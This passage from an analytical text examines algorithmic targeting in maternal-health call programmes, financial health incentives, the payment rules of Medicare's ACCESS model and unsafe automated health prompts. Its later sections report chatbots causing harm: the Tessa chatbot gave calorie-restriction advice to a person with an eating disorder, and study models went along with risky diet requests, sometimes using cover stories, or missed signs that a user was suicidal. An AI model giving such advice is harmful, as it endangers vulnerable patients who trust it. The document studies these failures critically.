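The iron result does not meet the usual threshold, so the chapter's summary is wrong about one of the three results. Its account of the birth-weight result is also doubtful. Answers earned a point if the baby weighed at least 2.5 kg, so the seven-point difference between the groups is in how heavy the babies were. Verma and colleagues interpret it as a sign that mothers had kept track of their babies' weight, but a separate question asked whether they knew the weight, and 99% of both groups did. It would be surprising if a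 call encouraging women to listen to messages had caused a difference that large in birth weight.

*Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results, which make the evidence look weaker still. Of the 22 comparisons, only those for calcium and birth weight had p-values below 0.05. If the calls had no effect and the questions were independent, there would still be about a 30% chance of two or more such results. A standard correction for 22 tests would require a p-value below about 0.002, and neither result meets that threshold. On several other questions, including the name of the pill that prevents anaemia, the called group scored slightly lower.

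The 2026 chapter also does not mention that the figures cover only the first two cohorts. Judging by the standard errors, the calcium result is based on about 950 women. The researchers found no significant difference in the third cohort, and they suggest that those women were already listening more. This may be right, but leaving out that cohort makes the results from the other two look more convincing.

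Another problem is how women entered each group. Health workers tried to ring 4,495 women and reached 3,469. Only women they reached could enter the survey's called group, while the control group had no such filter. Women who answer an unexpected call may have better access to a phone or more time, and either could also help them get calcium tablets. Dasgupta and colleagues matched the two groups on their Whittle indices, but the software calculates the index before anyone knows who will pick up. Everyone interviewed in either group had answered the survey call, which reduces this difference but does not remove it.

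The calls may have helped some women take calcium, and six more in every hundred would be a worthwhile gain, but this survey is too weak to establish that effect. It also can't show that the algorithm's choices mattered, because women in the control group got no calls.

### How predictions can repeat past neglect

When a woman joins mMitra, SAHELI has no record of her listening, so it predicts her behaviour from that of earlier members with similar characteristics, such as age, income, education, language and who owns the phone. Verma and colleagues found in 2023 that predictions based on these characteristics alone differed from the true probabilities by 0.40 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding six weeks of a woman's own listening data reduced the error only to 0.37.

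Errors like these can do the most harm to women whom a programme has served badly before. Suppose health workers used to ring at midday, when many husbands had the family's only phone at work. Few of the women who shared a phone would have answered, and few would have listened to more messages afterwards. A model trained on those records would predict that calls do little for women who share a phone and rank them low. They would then get few calls, leaving little new data to correct the model, even if an evening call would have worked well.

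This example is invented, but SAHELI's training data had gaps that make such a loop possible. Mate and colleagues had too few past calls to learn each woman's response, so they grouped the women into 40 clusters with similar listening patterns. A few clusters still lacked data on calls, so the researchers used estimates. In their trial, the index chose women from only four clusters in the first week and seven in the second, while taking turns reached women in 20 clusters. Such selective calling provides very little data on how the other women would respond.

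SAHELI also excludes women who have not listened to any message for six weeks. Many of their phone numbers are wrong or out of service, so the rule saves calls, but it also removes women who have temporarily lost access to a phone.

ARMMAN does not collect data on caste or religion, so its model cannot use either directly. Language, income and schooling may still partly stand in for them. Without data on caste and religion, nobody can use the programme's records to check whether some castes or religious groups get fewer calls.

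Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, checked for bias by income and education. They found no significant difference between the women chosen by the two training methods, and 94% of both sets were below the poverty line. But both methods could still neglect the same people. The poverty line is also a weak test here, because 94% of all the women in the programme are below it and it can't separate the poor from the very poor. A better check would compare the women who got calls with everyone eligible, and then compare how much the calls helped in each income and education group.

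### Fairer rules and what they cost

ARMMAN's staff noticed that the algorithm gave similar priority to women at very different levels of risk. The charity scores risk from 0 to 3, with one point each for low education, low income and not owning a phone. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) examined records of 2,127 women from a 2021 deployment and found that many calls went to women who scored 0 or 1. ARMMAN considers these women less suitable for calls because they have other sources of help.

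Jain and colleagues tried to direct calls to high-risk women by changing the algorithm's reward. The reward for low-risk women was the same whether or not they listened, so calling them could not increase it. For high-risk women, the reward remained the usual 0 or 1. This favoured high-risk women as a group, but the algorithm still chose the ones whose listening was easiest to increase. In simulation, 388 of the 597 high-risk women had no chance of a call.

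Their alternative lets a manager give an instruction such as "move calls from risk scores 0 and 1 to scores 2 and 3". The software rewrites past call lists to follow the instruction, then works out rewards that would have led to the rewritten lists. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from examples of good decisions. The manager sees a simulation of the effects before approving the change. With the learned rewards, only seven high-risk women had no chance of a call.

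As a result, lower-risk women received fewer calls and listened less. Some instructions also did little for the people they were meant to help. One that favoured women without their own phones gave them 54% more calls but raised their listening by only 1%. All these results come from simulations that use the estimated transition probabilities, so if the model underestimates how well calls work for these women, the simulations will also understate the benefit of calling them.

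A programme can also use simpler rules, such as guaranteeing everyone a minimum chance of a call, calling people in turn, or starting with those least likely to listen. The table shows the drawbacks of these rules in an invented programme with 500 women like Asha, 500 like Bina and 100 calls a week, where nobody is currently listening. The last column assumes that the model is wrong about Bina's group, and that a call raises their chance of listening by 0.25 instead of the predicted 0.05.

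| Rule | Calls to Asha's group | Calls to Bina's group | Extra listeners next week | Extra listeners if the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest index first | 100 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| At least a 4% chance for everyone | 80 | 20 | 25 | 29 |
| Taking turns | 50 | 50 | 17.5 | 27.5 |
| Least likely to listen first | 0 | 100 | 5 | 25 |

If the predictions are right, guaranteeing a minimum loses a sixth of the extra listeners, and taking turns loses over 40%. Both losses are much smaller if the predictions are wrong. The 20 guaranteed calls would also produce the data needed to find the mistake, which the first rule would never produce.

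These totals count a week of listening as equally valuable for everyone. A call is six times as likely to make Asha listen as it is to make Bina listen, so, looking only at the next week, ringing Bina is the better choice if listening is worth more than six times as much to her. ARMMAN's view that high-risk women have more to gain favours ringing Bina, but nobody has measured whether the difference is anywhere near that large. How much listening is worth to each woman is a judgement for the charity and the women it serves, and using an algorithm that gives everyone the same reward settles it without their input. A company that earns money from measurable improvement may have a financial reason to keep the rewards equal.

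The main objection to taking turns is that it wastes scarce calls. Mate and colleagues argue that without their kind of targeting, calls "may not yield any benefits", and their trial gives this some support. With the same number of calls, taking turns prevented far fewer drops than the index did. In the first week, 36% of the turn-taking calls went to women who were already listening.

An earlier pilot gives reason to doubt the stronger claim. In *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Nishtala, Madaan and colleagues (2021) used a model to identify women likely to lose interest, and assigned 1,627 of them to get a call without ranking them by how much a call would help. Over the following months, 37.6% of this group listened properly to more than half of the messages they answered, compared with 23.3% of a similar group that got no calls. The pilot excluded women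 who had listened to fewer than two messages in their first 60 days, so it can't show whether calls help the least engaged.

Taking turns in order of enrolment is therefore a weak comparison for the Whittle index. A stronger one would be taking turns among women who have recently stopped listening. That rule needs no predictions from income or education, and it is easy to explain to a woman who asks why she didn't get a call. None of these trials compared it with the index, so it is unclear how much listening a programme would lose by choosing the fairer rule.

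## Financial incentives for patients and for programmes

Staff can ring only a few patients a week, but a programme can offer money to everyone it enrols. Bachireddy, Joung and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Different Financial Incentive Structures on Promoting Physical Activity Among Adults*, report that more than a quarter of large US employers and at least 15 state Medicaid programmes, which insure people on low incomes, offered financial incentives for health. The offers take several forms:

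- Cash, or points that patients exchange for cash, pays a set amount for each act, such as a dollar for each day's pills.
- A lottery gives a chance of a prize for each act. A 1% chance of $100 costs the programme a dollar on average, but some people find it more attractive than a dollar.
- A deposit is the patient's own money, which she gets back only if she meets a goal. It relies on people trying harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain.
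- A premium discount makes insurance cheaper for people who join a programme or reach a target, and therefore relatively dearer for everyone else.

An algorithm can adapt financial incentives to the individual. A contextual bandit can treat "offer $1" and "offer $2" as two actions, just as it treats two messages, and learn which works better for which patients. It can also make larger offers on days when a patient usually skips her walk, or change the framing by describing the same $2 as a reward for walking or as money she will lose by staying in.

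### What payments achieved

Bachireddy and colleagues ran a two-week trial in June 2014 with 3,515 users of Achievement, an online platform that pays people for the steps their pedometers record. They left out the most active 30% of users. The control group kept the platform's usual rate of 10 cents per 10,000 steps. The other three groups were offered an average of $2 per 10,000 steps. The rate stayed constant for one group, rose from 50 cents to $3.50 for another, and fell from $3.50 to 50 cents for the third.

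| Payment schedule | Extra steps a day, compared with the control group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 307 | 92 to 522 |
| Falling | 97 | 15 to 179 |
| Rising | 2 | −82 to 85 |

In the week after the bonus ended, the constant group still walked about 330 more steps a day than the control group. In the second and third weeks, no group differed significantly from the control group.

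The constant rate's apparent advantage is less certain than it looks in the table. The margin of error for the constant group is more than two and a half times as wide as for the others, although all the groups were about the same size. A few people with very large changes may account for much of the group's average. The difference between the constant and falling schedules was also not quite significant (p = 0.06), and Bachireddy and colleagues describe their advance registration of the trial as vague.

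Paying for every step is also wasteful. People on the constant rate averaged 7,276 steps a day, but only 307 of those were extra, so roughly 95% of the bonus paid for walking they would have done anyway.

Financial incentives have also done little to get patients to take their medicine after a heart attack. HeartStrong, a US trial that Kevin Volpp and colleagues published in 2017, gave about 1,000 patients electronic pill bottles, a daily lottery for those who took their pills, and support from a friend or relative. About 500 others had usual care. Over a year, the proportion of days covered was 46% with the package and 42% without, a difference that chance could explain, and the package did not significantly reduce readmissions. Because patients received all three together, the trial can't isolate the lottery's effect.

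Neither trial adapted payments to the individual, so neither shows whether an algorithm could do better. The step trial is a reason for caution, though, because two plausible ways of varying the payment rate over time did worse than keeping it constant.

### Pressure, illness, faking and motivation

An offer of $2 is harder to refuse for someone who is short of money for food. She may walk on a bad knee to earn it, or hand over data she would rather keep private. But the same $2 might cover the bus fare to a clinic she couldn't otherwise reach. The step trial doesn't show which effect is more common, because the platform didn't routinely collect demographic data. The concern about pressure is greatest for premium discounts, which can be worth far more than a few dollars. US law limits some of these discounts.

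Paying for activity also penalises people who fall ill. In the rising group, someone who had flu on the last two days lost seven times as much per missed step as someone who had it on the first two. A deposit is harsher because the sick patient loses her own money. A programme could pause the offer during illness, as it can pause messages. Some people would falsely claim to be ill, but with payments of a dollar or two a day, accepting patients' word may be cheaper than checking it.

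Money also gives people a reason to fake data. Someone can shake a pedometer, open a pill bottle without taking a pill, or ring the 99DOTS number and throw the tablet away. Paying for these signals would make them less reliable, and an algorithm would then learn which offers produce the most convincing data. Widespread faking is unlikely in the step trial, however, because the rising group could have earned the same kind of bonus by shaking a pedometer, yet it recorded almost no extra steps. It is more plausible that the paid groups wore their pedometers more, which may also have affected DIAMANTE's step counts. On an average day of the step trial, 79.7% of the constant group used their pedometers, compared with 76.4% of the control group. The investigators reduced the effect of this difference by filling in missing days from each person's earlier average.

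Some psychologists argue that payment weakens inner motivation, so people who once walked for pleasure stop walking when the payments end. If this happened in the trial, the paid groups should have walked less than the control group afterwards. None walked significantly less. The rising group came closest in the first week, at 68 fewer steps a day, with a confidence interval from 175 fewer to 38 more. This is only mildly reassuring, because two weeks is a short time in which to lose motivation. The control group also earned a little for its steps throughout, so the trial compared higher pay with lower pay, not with no pay.

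### Different prices for the same walk

If most of a flat payment goes to people who would have walked anyway, a programme can save money by predicting who they are. Suppose that Ruth's programme values a walk at $4 and can offer her nothing, 50 cents or $2. The software estimates

expected gain = chance of a walk × ($4 − payment)

and picks the offer with the highest result. The table compares Ruth with Omar, another invented patient, using invented chances.

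| Offer | Ruth's chance of walking | Expected gain | Omar's chance of walking | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | $2.40 | 10% | $0.40 |
| $0.50 | 80% | $2.80 | 20% | $0.70 |
| $2 | 90% | $1.80 | 70% | $1.40 |

The software offers Ruth 50 cents and Omar $2 for the same walk. With these tailored offers, they take an average of 1.5 walks a day together, at a cost of $1.80. Offering both of them $2 would produce 1.6 walks and cost $3.20. A health service could spend the $1.40 saved each day on more patients.

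The objection depends partly on why Ruth accepts less. The programme may be paying her less because she enjoys walking and is already motivated, or because she is poor enough for 50 cents to matter. The algorithm records only that she accepts, so it would treat both cases alike. A programme could therefore end up paying its poorest members the least, even if it never collected income data.

Patients can also learn how the software behaves. If it raises the offer when someone stops walking, a patient can stop for a week to get a higher offer. People who keep walking get no increase, and may resent this if they compare offers with a friend.

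Vitality could use its data on members' "propensity for incentives" to pay people different amounts for the same act, but the data are not evidence that it does so.

### What insurers and vendors gain

The $4 in the example is what a walk is worth to the programme, which may differ from what it is worth to Ruth. An insurer saves money if her claims fall while she is still a customer. If walking now prevents a heart attack in 12 years, a different insurer may get the saving, so the first has a financial reason to prefer quick results. An insurer can also profit without improving anyone's health, because a discount for walking appeals most to people who already walk, and they tend to have lower claims.

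A vendor's financial incentives depend on its contract, which may pay for active users or refills rather than better health. Some vendors also measure their own success, as CueZen did with NudgeRank. Paying vendors for health results should bring their interests closer to patients', and the US government is testing this on a large scale.

### How Medicare's ACCESS model pays

ACCESS is a payment experiment in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. It pays organisations that use technology to manage chronic conditions, and withholds part of the money if too few of their patients reach health targets. It began on 5 July 2026 and will run until 30 June 2036, according to the *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that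 runs Medicare.

*New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* (Payerchin, 2026) reports that CMS had accepted 160 organisations into the model by September, including app developers and makers of wearable devices. PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians in long-term care, says that most of those accepted by April had never served Medicare patients.

CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets these maximum annual payments per patient until the end of 2027:

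| Conditions | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, or at least two of high cholesterol, excess weight and prediabetes | $360 | $180 |
| Diabetes, moderate chronic kidney disease or artery disease | $420 | $210 |
| Chronic muscle, bone or joint pain | $180 | None |
| Depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 |

Medicare pays 80% of each amount and the patient owes the other 20%, which an organisation may waive if it does so for everyone. The organisation receives an extra $15 in the first year for each rural patient in the first two groups. Medicare pays separately for drugs and laboratory tests.

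These rates are low for a year's care. The highest comes to $35 a month, which has to cover staff, software and often a connected blood pressure cuff. If a nurse's time cost a hypothetical $60 an hour, $35 would pay for 35 minutes a month and leave nothing for software or equipment. The rates therefore give organisations an incentive to automate.

CMS pays its share monthly until it has paid half, then withholds the rest until the patient's 12 months are over. To count as a success, a patient with high blood pressure must end with a systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) below 130 or at least 15 points lower than at the start. She must also meet a weight target and, if she has high cholesterol or prediabetes, targets for those. She doesn't count as a success if she misses any target or if a required final measure isn't reported on time.

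An organisation gets full payment if at least 50% of its patients succeed. Below that, its payment falls in proportion, but never by more than half:

share of full payment = success rate ÷ 50%, with a minimum of 50% and a maximum of 100%

For an organisation with 100 first-year patients at the $420 rate, Medicare's full share is $33,600.

| Patients who meet every target | Medicare pays |
|---|---|
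| 20 | $16,800 |
| 25 | $16,800 |
| 40 | $26,880 |
| 50 | $33,600 |
| 80 | $33,600 |

Between 25 and 50 successes, each additional success earns the organisation $672, twice Medicare's full payment for one patient. Outside that range, an extra success earns nothing, although CMS may expel organisations with very poor results. CMS says on its model page that the threshold will rise with each year of participation, but the current payment rules keep it at 50% for everyone until the end of 2027.

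### What the payment rule rewards

The following are predictions from the rules, not reports of what organisations have done.

An organisation benefits most financially from enrolling patients who are already close to their targets. Someone with a systolic pressure of 132 needs to lower it by three points, while someone at 160 needs to lower it by 15. Additional health conditions matter even more, because a patient must meet all the targets. In a hypothetical example, a patient with an 80% chance of meeting each of four independent targets has a 41% chance of meeting all four, yet she brings in the same payment as a patient with fewer targets. The request for applications also allows organisations to receive the full first-year rate for some patients who already meet every target, provided another clinician referred them.

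CMS has tried to limit this selection. It measures improvement from each patient's starting point, so a patient at 160 doesn't have to reach 130 in a year. Organisations can exclude extra groups of patients only with CMS's approval, and can't exclude a whole condition. CMS will also publish each organisation's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were. These measures don't stop a company from aiming its advertising at healthier people.

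Once patients have enrolled, the threshold affects which patients get attention. A company expecting 40 successes in 100 has a strong reason to concentrate on the ten patients nearest their targets. A company expecting 60 has no immediate financial reason to help the other 40. An algorithm that used this payment as its reward could learn to ignore the sickest patients, much as SAHELI ranked women like Bina low. The published results are the main safeguard because they would still show whether 60% or 80% of patients succeeded.

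Timing is another weak point. For blood pressure and similar measures, organisations can submit final results from 90 days before the end of the year until 60 days after it. For pain and mood, the window opens 180 days before the end. A patient who reaches her targets early still counts as a success if she later deteriorates. The request for applications had required final results at the end of the year even for patients who met their targets early, to show that the improvement had lasted. The newer rules still require this reporting, but only for monitoring.

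A company could therefore send more prompts as the window opens, measure repeatedly and submit the first set of passing results. A patient with a 40% chance of passing on any one attempt would have a 92% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. One person's readings are correlated, so the gain would be smaller in practice, but blood pressure varies enough from day to day for the choice of date to matter.

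Increasing medication is another quick way to meet the target, and the company doesn't pay for the drugs. The blood pressure target has no lower limit, so a reading of 95 counts as much as one of 125. The example of sufficient improvement in the request for applications was a 10-point fall, but the payment rules now require 15, which adds to the pressure to increase medication. CMS says it will look for signs of excessive treatment and may remove organisations that persistently overtreat. Each organisation must also appoint a doctor as medical director and, if the patient agrees, send updates to the patient's usual doctor.

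Pain and mood scores come from the patient's own answers. A company could send the questionnaire just after a friendly coaching session, when a grateful patient might give more favourable answers. CMS accepts self-reported weight, but not self-reported blood pressure or laboratory results.

Dropping patients who are likely to fail would be harder. An organisation can remove someone only for a few reasons, such as a move out of its area, a loss of Medicare eligibility or a documented loss of contact. Patients who choose to leave or stop responding still count in its success rate, so losing them doesn't improve it. This is one of the model's best safeguards, but it also gives the company a reason to keep contacting a patient who has stopped replying because she is well and tired of messages, since she would count as a failure.

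A separate penalty applies when more than 10% of an organisation's patients start certain similar services elsewhere, such as an assessment by an outside psychiatrist. This penalty is meant to avoid paying twice for the same care. It can cut payment by up to 25%, and CMS applies only the larger of this penalty and the one for missed targets. But the rules also require organisations to refer patients whose needs go beyond the service, and a company near the 10% limit would lose money by making some of those referrals. Patients can still see any Medicare doctor, but an app that messages them every day has many opportunities to discourage them from doing so.

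### What has happened so far

ACCESS is too new for anyone to know which of these predictions will come true. The first patients finish their 12 months in July 2027, although organisations can start submitting final results for pain and mood in January. Vaidya (2026), in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*, reports that CMS will expand the model before then, adding heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorders and tobacco cessation in spring 2027 and extending the payment period for chronic pain. Payerchin quotes a speech in which the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that private insurers covering 165 million Americans have pledged to adopt similar payments. A flaw in the formula could therefore spread well beyond Medicare.

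An earlier Medicare experiment shows that paying for results can change care without saving money. In 2023, the Kidney Care Choices model raised the number of patients who started dialysis in the recommended way by 31% and the use of home dialysis by 10%. It also increased Medicare's net spending by $304.8 million, mainly because of the incentive payments (McNulty, 2026, *Nephrologists Weigh Wins, Losses From 5 Years of Value-Based Kidney Care*). Kidney specialists said that payment cuts and benchmark changes had since driven some practices out of the model. ACCESS organisations can also leave with 180 days' notice, and must then refer their patients elsewhere.

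CMS has built a randomised comparison into ACCESS, which will give better evidence than the organisations' own success rates. In the first year, one in ten people who try to join will go into a control group and keep their ordinary Medicare care for 12 months. Because assignment is random, an organisation that recruits mostly healthy people will have equally healthy people in its control group, so it can't take credit for their good health. Evaluators will use insurance claims and surveys to compare the groups' costs, use of services and health outcomes. If organisations report that most patients met their targets but the two groups fare equally well, the payments will have improved measurements without improving health.

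## Prompts that are unsafe for the patient's condition

A prompt can injure a patient who follows it. Often the advice is good for most people but dangerous for that patient because of a fact the software doesn't have.

### Good advice for somebody else

Suppose Ruth feels tightness in her chest on the stairs on Sunday evening, and at nine on Monday the software suggests a walk. New chest pain nine weeks after a heart attack needs urgent medical attention, and she shouldn't exercise until a clinician has assessed it. But the software's summary of her state covers her steps, app use and feelings about exercise, not her symptoms. She may even get more prompts, because the pain makes her walk less and the software can't distinguish that from lost motivation. VALENTINE's availability check wouldn't have stopped the message either, since it tested only for a recent heartbeat reading.

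A reminder about a missed dose can lead a patient to take two. She may have already taken the dose from a weekly pill organiser, so her electronic bottle didn't record it, or she may have missed yesterday's tablet and decide to catch up. Doubling a blood thinner can cause bleeding, and doubling some diabetes drugs can lower blood sugar dangerously. To word the reminder safely, the software would need the time of the last dose she took and the rule for late doses of that drug, but a bottle sensor provides neither.

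A system may prompt a patient to take a drug that the doctor has stopped if its data doesn't include the stop order. Calorie targets are ordinary advice in many diabetes and heart programmes, but they can be unsafe for a patient whose eating disorder isn't in the system's data. Often the patient's doctor is also unaware of the disorder. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people with eating disorders may see restricting food as progress towards a personal goal, not as a symptom, so they may not report the disorder when a form asks about illness.

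### A correct reminder from an old list

*Discontinued Medications* (Mankey and Varkey, 2014) describes a 69-year-old man who took the blood thinner warfarin because of an irregular heartbeat and an earlier stroke. He went to hospital with bleeding around his brain. Doctors restarted the warfarin after his headache had gone, but he bled again a day later, so they stopped it and left it off the medication list he took home. A few days later, his pharmacy posted him warfarin. He was confused but started taking it again. A blood test at his follow-up appointment revealed the mistake, and a scan found no new bleeding.

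The case involved no adherence software. The table adds an invented reminder programme that copies its drug list from the pharmacy and monitors an electronic pill bottle. The day numbers are also invented.

| Day | What happens | Hospital's list | Pharmacy's list | Reminder programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He enters hospital | Warfarin | Warfarin | Sends daily reminders |
| 5 | Doctors stop the warfarin | No warfarin | Warfarin | Sends daily reminders |
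| 9 | He goes home | No warfarin | Warfarin | Flags a week of missed doses |
| 12 | The parcel arrives | No warfarin | Warfarin, just dispensed | Logs a refill and sends a reminder |
| 13 | He takes a tablet | No warfarin | Warfarin | Logs a success |

The reminder on day 12 repeats the wording of one he got a month earlier, when it was correct. It would probably lead him to wrongly dismiss his doubts about the parcel, because the pharmacy and the programme seem to agree, though both rely on the same outdated list. From day 13 the error is harder to spot, since such a programme counts refills and bottle openings as improvement. A learning algorithm would raise its estimate of how well the message works.

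The simplest check is to pause all drug reminders when a patient enters hospital and restart them only after someone has compared the programme's list with the discharge list. On day 9, that comparison would have shown warfarin on only one of the lists. The reminder on day 12 could also have offered the reply "my doctor stopped this". The patient was already puzzled by the parcel and might well have chosen it.

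Neither check would have stopped the parcel, because the pharmacy never received the stop order. Mankey and Varkey explain that pharmacies received new prescriptions automatically but were not automatically told when a doctor stopped a drug. Electronic cancellation messages can solve much of this problem. *Pharmacy e-Prescription Dispensing Before and After CancelRx Implementation* (2023) reports that pharmacies in one US health system had dispensed 8.0% of prescriptions after a clinician stopped them, and that this fell to 1.4% once the system introduced these messages. About 14% of stopped prescriptions still produced no message.

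In an earlier Massachusetts study, clinicians had stopped 83,902 prescriptions, but their medical group's own pharmacies dispensed 1,218 of them again within a year. The lead author, Adrienne Allen, estimated from a sample of records that about 12% of those caused harm, such as low blood pressure or a slow heart rate (ACP Internist's *‘Discontinued’ medications a problem when using EHRs* (2013)). By that estimate, roughly one in 570 stopped prescriptions led to harm. The true rate may have been higher, because the study did not count outside pharmacies. Allen agreed that a patient who finds an automatic refill waiting may think the doctor has restarted the drug.

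A correct medication list also goes out of date quickly. Anderson, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Medication Errors and Gaps in Medication Discharge Planning for Hospitalized Older Adults*, followed 151 people aged 65 or over who left hospital with changes to their heart, blood pressure or diabetes drugs. Within 90 days, clinicians had altered a third of those changes. Asking patients helps, but their answers can be wrong. Although 93% said they understood what each drug was for, a week after discharge 39% were making at least one mistake, such as still taking a stopped drug. At 90 days, 50% were. A reminder programme therefore needs to update its list regularly, and to stop naming drugs in its reminders when it can't.

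### Tessa

When software composes a new answer to each question, clinicians cannot read every message in advance. An eating disorder charity in the United States found in 2023 that this can matter a great deal.

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) funded a chatbot called Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. Its developers limited it to prewritten replies, but in 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that generated new ones. In May 2023, as NEDA was closing its telephone helpline and promoting Tessa, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder for years, asked the chatbot how it supported people with eating disorders. Its advice included losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice,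 raising fears about AI* (2023), NEDA took Tessa down less than a day after Maxwell sent the association screenshots.

Cass's chief executive said the new feature was part of NEDA's contract, but NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told the charity about it. Either way, users no longer had the version the researchers had tested. Maxwell was trying the chatbot out, and the reporting includes no case of a patient becoming ill after following its advice.

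Prewritten replies had also caused problems. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorder charity complained that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with ones like fruit. Cass said this text was prewritten, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Limiting a chatbot to approved messages offers little protection if nobody can establish who approved them.

Later cases involve general-purpose and companion chatbots, not adherence programmes. *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger et al., 2026) cites 2024 news reports that Character.AI hosted pro-anorexia chatbots for young users. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites case reports of chatbots that encouraged people to stop psychiatric drugs abruptly, which can cause withdrawal or relapse. A patient could also ask an adherence coach about stopping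 her medication, and might trust the answer more because it came from her health service.

### How language model coaches go wrong

Liu and Liu cite a 2025 evaluation of clinical summaries written by language models, which found hallucinations (invented facts) in 1.47% and clinically important omissions in 3.45%. These rates may differ in open conversation. Omissions deserve at least as much attention as hallucinations, because advice with no false statements can still be dangerous, such as "try a brisk walk" without "unless you have chest pain".

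Models also tend to go along with the user's plan, even a bad one. Pucci and colleagues wrote 11,712 prompts that combined a statement about the user with a request. Some were neutral, such as asking what to eat today. Others disclosed an eating disorder, asked for a very restrictive diet or gave a cover story, such as wanting a 1,000-calorie plan for a friend with bulimia. A clinician rated 268 of the replies. Up to about 30% of replies to neutral requests were unsafe, rising to 68.2% in risky contexts. None of the three models consistently refused when any advice would have been unsafe.

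These were small models from 2024, and the clinician was one of the paper's authors, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. Wang and colleagues tested GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, which are newer and in one case much larger. They used 97 real questions from an eating disorder forum. A typical question, paraphrased, came from someone close to her ultimate goal weight who wanted to lose 20 pounds in a month. Each model answered every question first without a user profile and then with 16 short profiles that varied race, gender and body mass index. Most profiles also mentioned an eating disorder. Another language model graded the answers for seven kinds of harm.

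High-risk answers were about twice as common when the question came without a profile. An explicit sign of an eating disorder raised the safety score by 10 to 14 points out of 100. The models could therefore answer more carefully, but often didn't when the only clues were in the wording of the question. An adherence programme that holds a relevant diagnosis should pass it to its coach, if the patient agrees. This won't protect people without a diagnosis, and some of them may get worse answers than others. Body size affected safety most. Wang and colleagues think the models may rely on the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin white women. If so, heavier people, the usual members of weight-loss programmes, would have less protection.

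*The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* cites evidence that looks more favourable, a 2026 study in which ChatGPT-5 appeared to identify eating disorders in written cases more consistently than clinicians did. The two findings are compatible because a model given a written case is asked what is wrong with someone, whereas a model answering a forum user who asks how to lose weight has to notice the problem without being asked. Missed crises follow the same pattern. Liu and Liu cite evaluations in which some therapy chatbots gave information about lethal methods without recognising that the user was suicidal.

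The choice of raters also matters, because a fluent but unsafe reply can seem safe to someone without medical training. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) used 18 general raters to judge qualities such as helpfulness and relevance, but reserved safety ratings for 15 raters with clinical knowledge.

These risks are harder to accept because it is unclear whether coaching by language models works. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week randomised trial of a diet coaching chatbot with 81 people. Adding language models did not consistently improve how well people kept to their diets, how they felt about dieting or how much they used the chatbot.

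### How often trials look for harm

Laboratory tests show that a model can give bad advice, but not how often patients follow it and come to harm. Trials could help measure this, but many don't record adverse events (any harm to a participant during the trial, whatever its cause).

Linardon, Fuller-Tyszkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials*, found that only 55 of 171 trials of mental health apps reported adverse events. *Effectiveness of mHealth Interventions Aimed at Promoting Physical Activity* found that 8 of 17 studies of activity programmes for workers did so. In *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment*, the count was 15 of 77, and those 15 relied on dropout numbers, which miss anyone who was harmed but stayed. The problem also occurs outside software. *Invisible Harms, Visible Benefits?* reviewed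 309 studies of physical activity for people with neurodevelopmental disorders, and only 14 had planned in advance how to monitor harm.

Treating an unreported harm as no harm repeats the mistake of counting a patient's silence as success. The number of harms recorded also depends on how they are collected. *Using Postmarket Surveillance to Assess Safety-Related Events in a Digital Rehabilitation App* counted only problems that users of the Kaia app mentioned unprompted to a coach or to customer support. The paper acknowledges that this method probably missed many problems and that users cannot report their own deaths. A programme that monitors harms more carefully can also look more dangerous than others, as may have happened in the tuberculosis trials in which patients with digital tools reported more side effects.

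The trials that recorded harms found no clear increase among app users, but they don't rule one out. In the mental health trials with usable data, 6.7% of app users got worse, and the control groups did no better. *The Effect and Safety of App-Based Interventions for Populations With Osteoarthritis* found 59 adverse events among 197 app users and 48 among 200 people receiving usual care, including muscle pain and falls during exercise. The odds were 33% higher with the apps, but the confidence interval runs from 16% lower to 112% higher. Those figures come from four trials, and six of the other eight did not mention adverse events.

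*Behaviour change techniques in eHealth interventions for older, frail, or sarcopenic adults* counted 15 serious events in the groups with digital programmes and 3 in the control groups. These are raw counts from inconsistent reports, and the average number of events of any kind per person was almost the same (0.15 and 0.14). The counts don't show that the programmes caused harm, but they are a good reason to monitor properly for harm. None of the studies described any safety monitoring beyond oversight by the researchers.

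Even careful trials miss rare injuries, as *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on reporting trials, points out. If n people use a programme and none comes to harm, the true rate could still be as high as about

3 / n

at the usual 95% confidence level. For 110 people, the size of VALENTINE's text group, that is 2.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in injuries from 1% to 2%, a trial needs about 2,300 people in each group, far more than took part in the year-long trial of automated diabetes prevention. "No serious adverse events" in a small trial is therefore compatible with a risk that would injure thousands of people in a national programme.

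Listing possible harms before a trial starts is better practice and takes little effort. The protocol for *Bump2Baby & Me+ (B2B&Me+)*, a coaching programme to prevent diabetes in pregnancy, lists inappropriate advice, anxiety and exercise injuries as adverse events, so the investigators have a reason to look for them.

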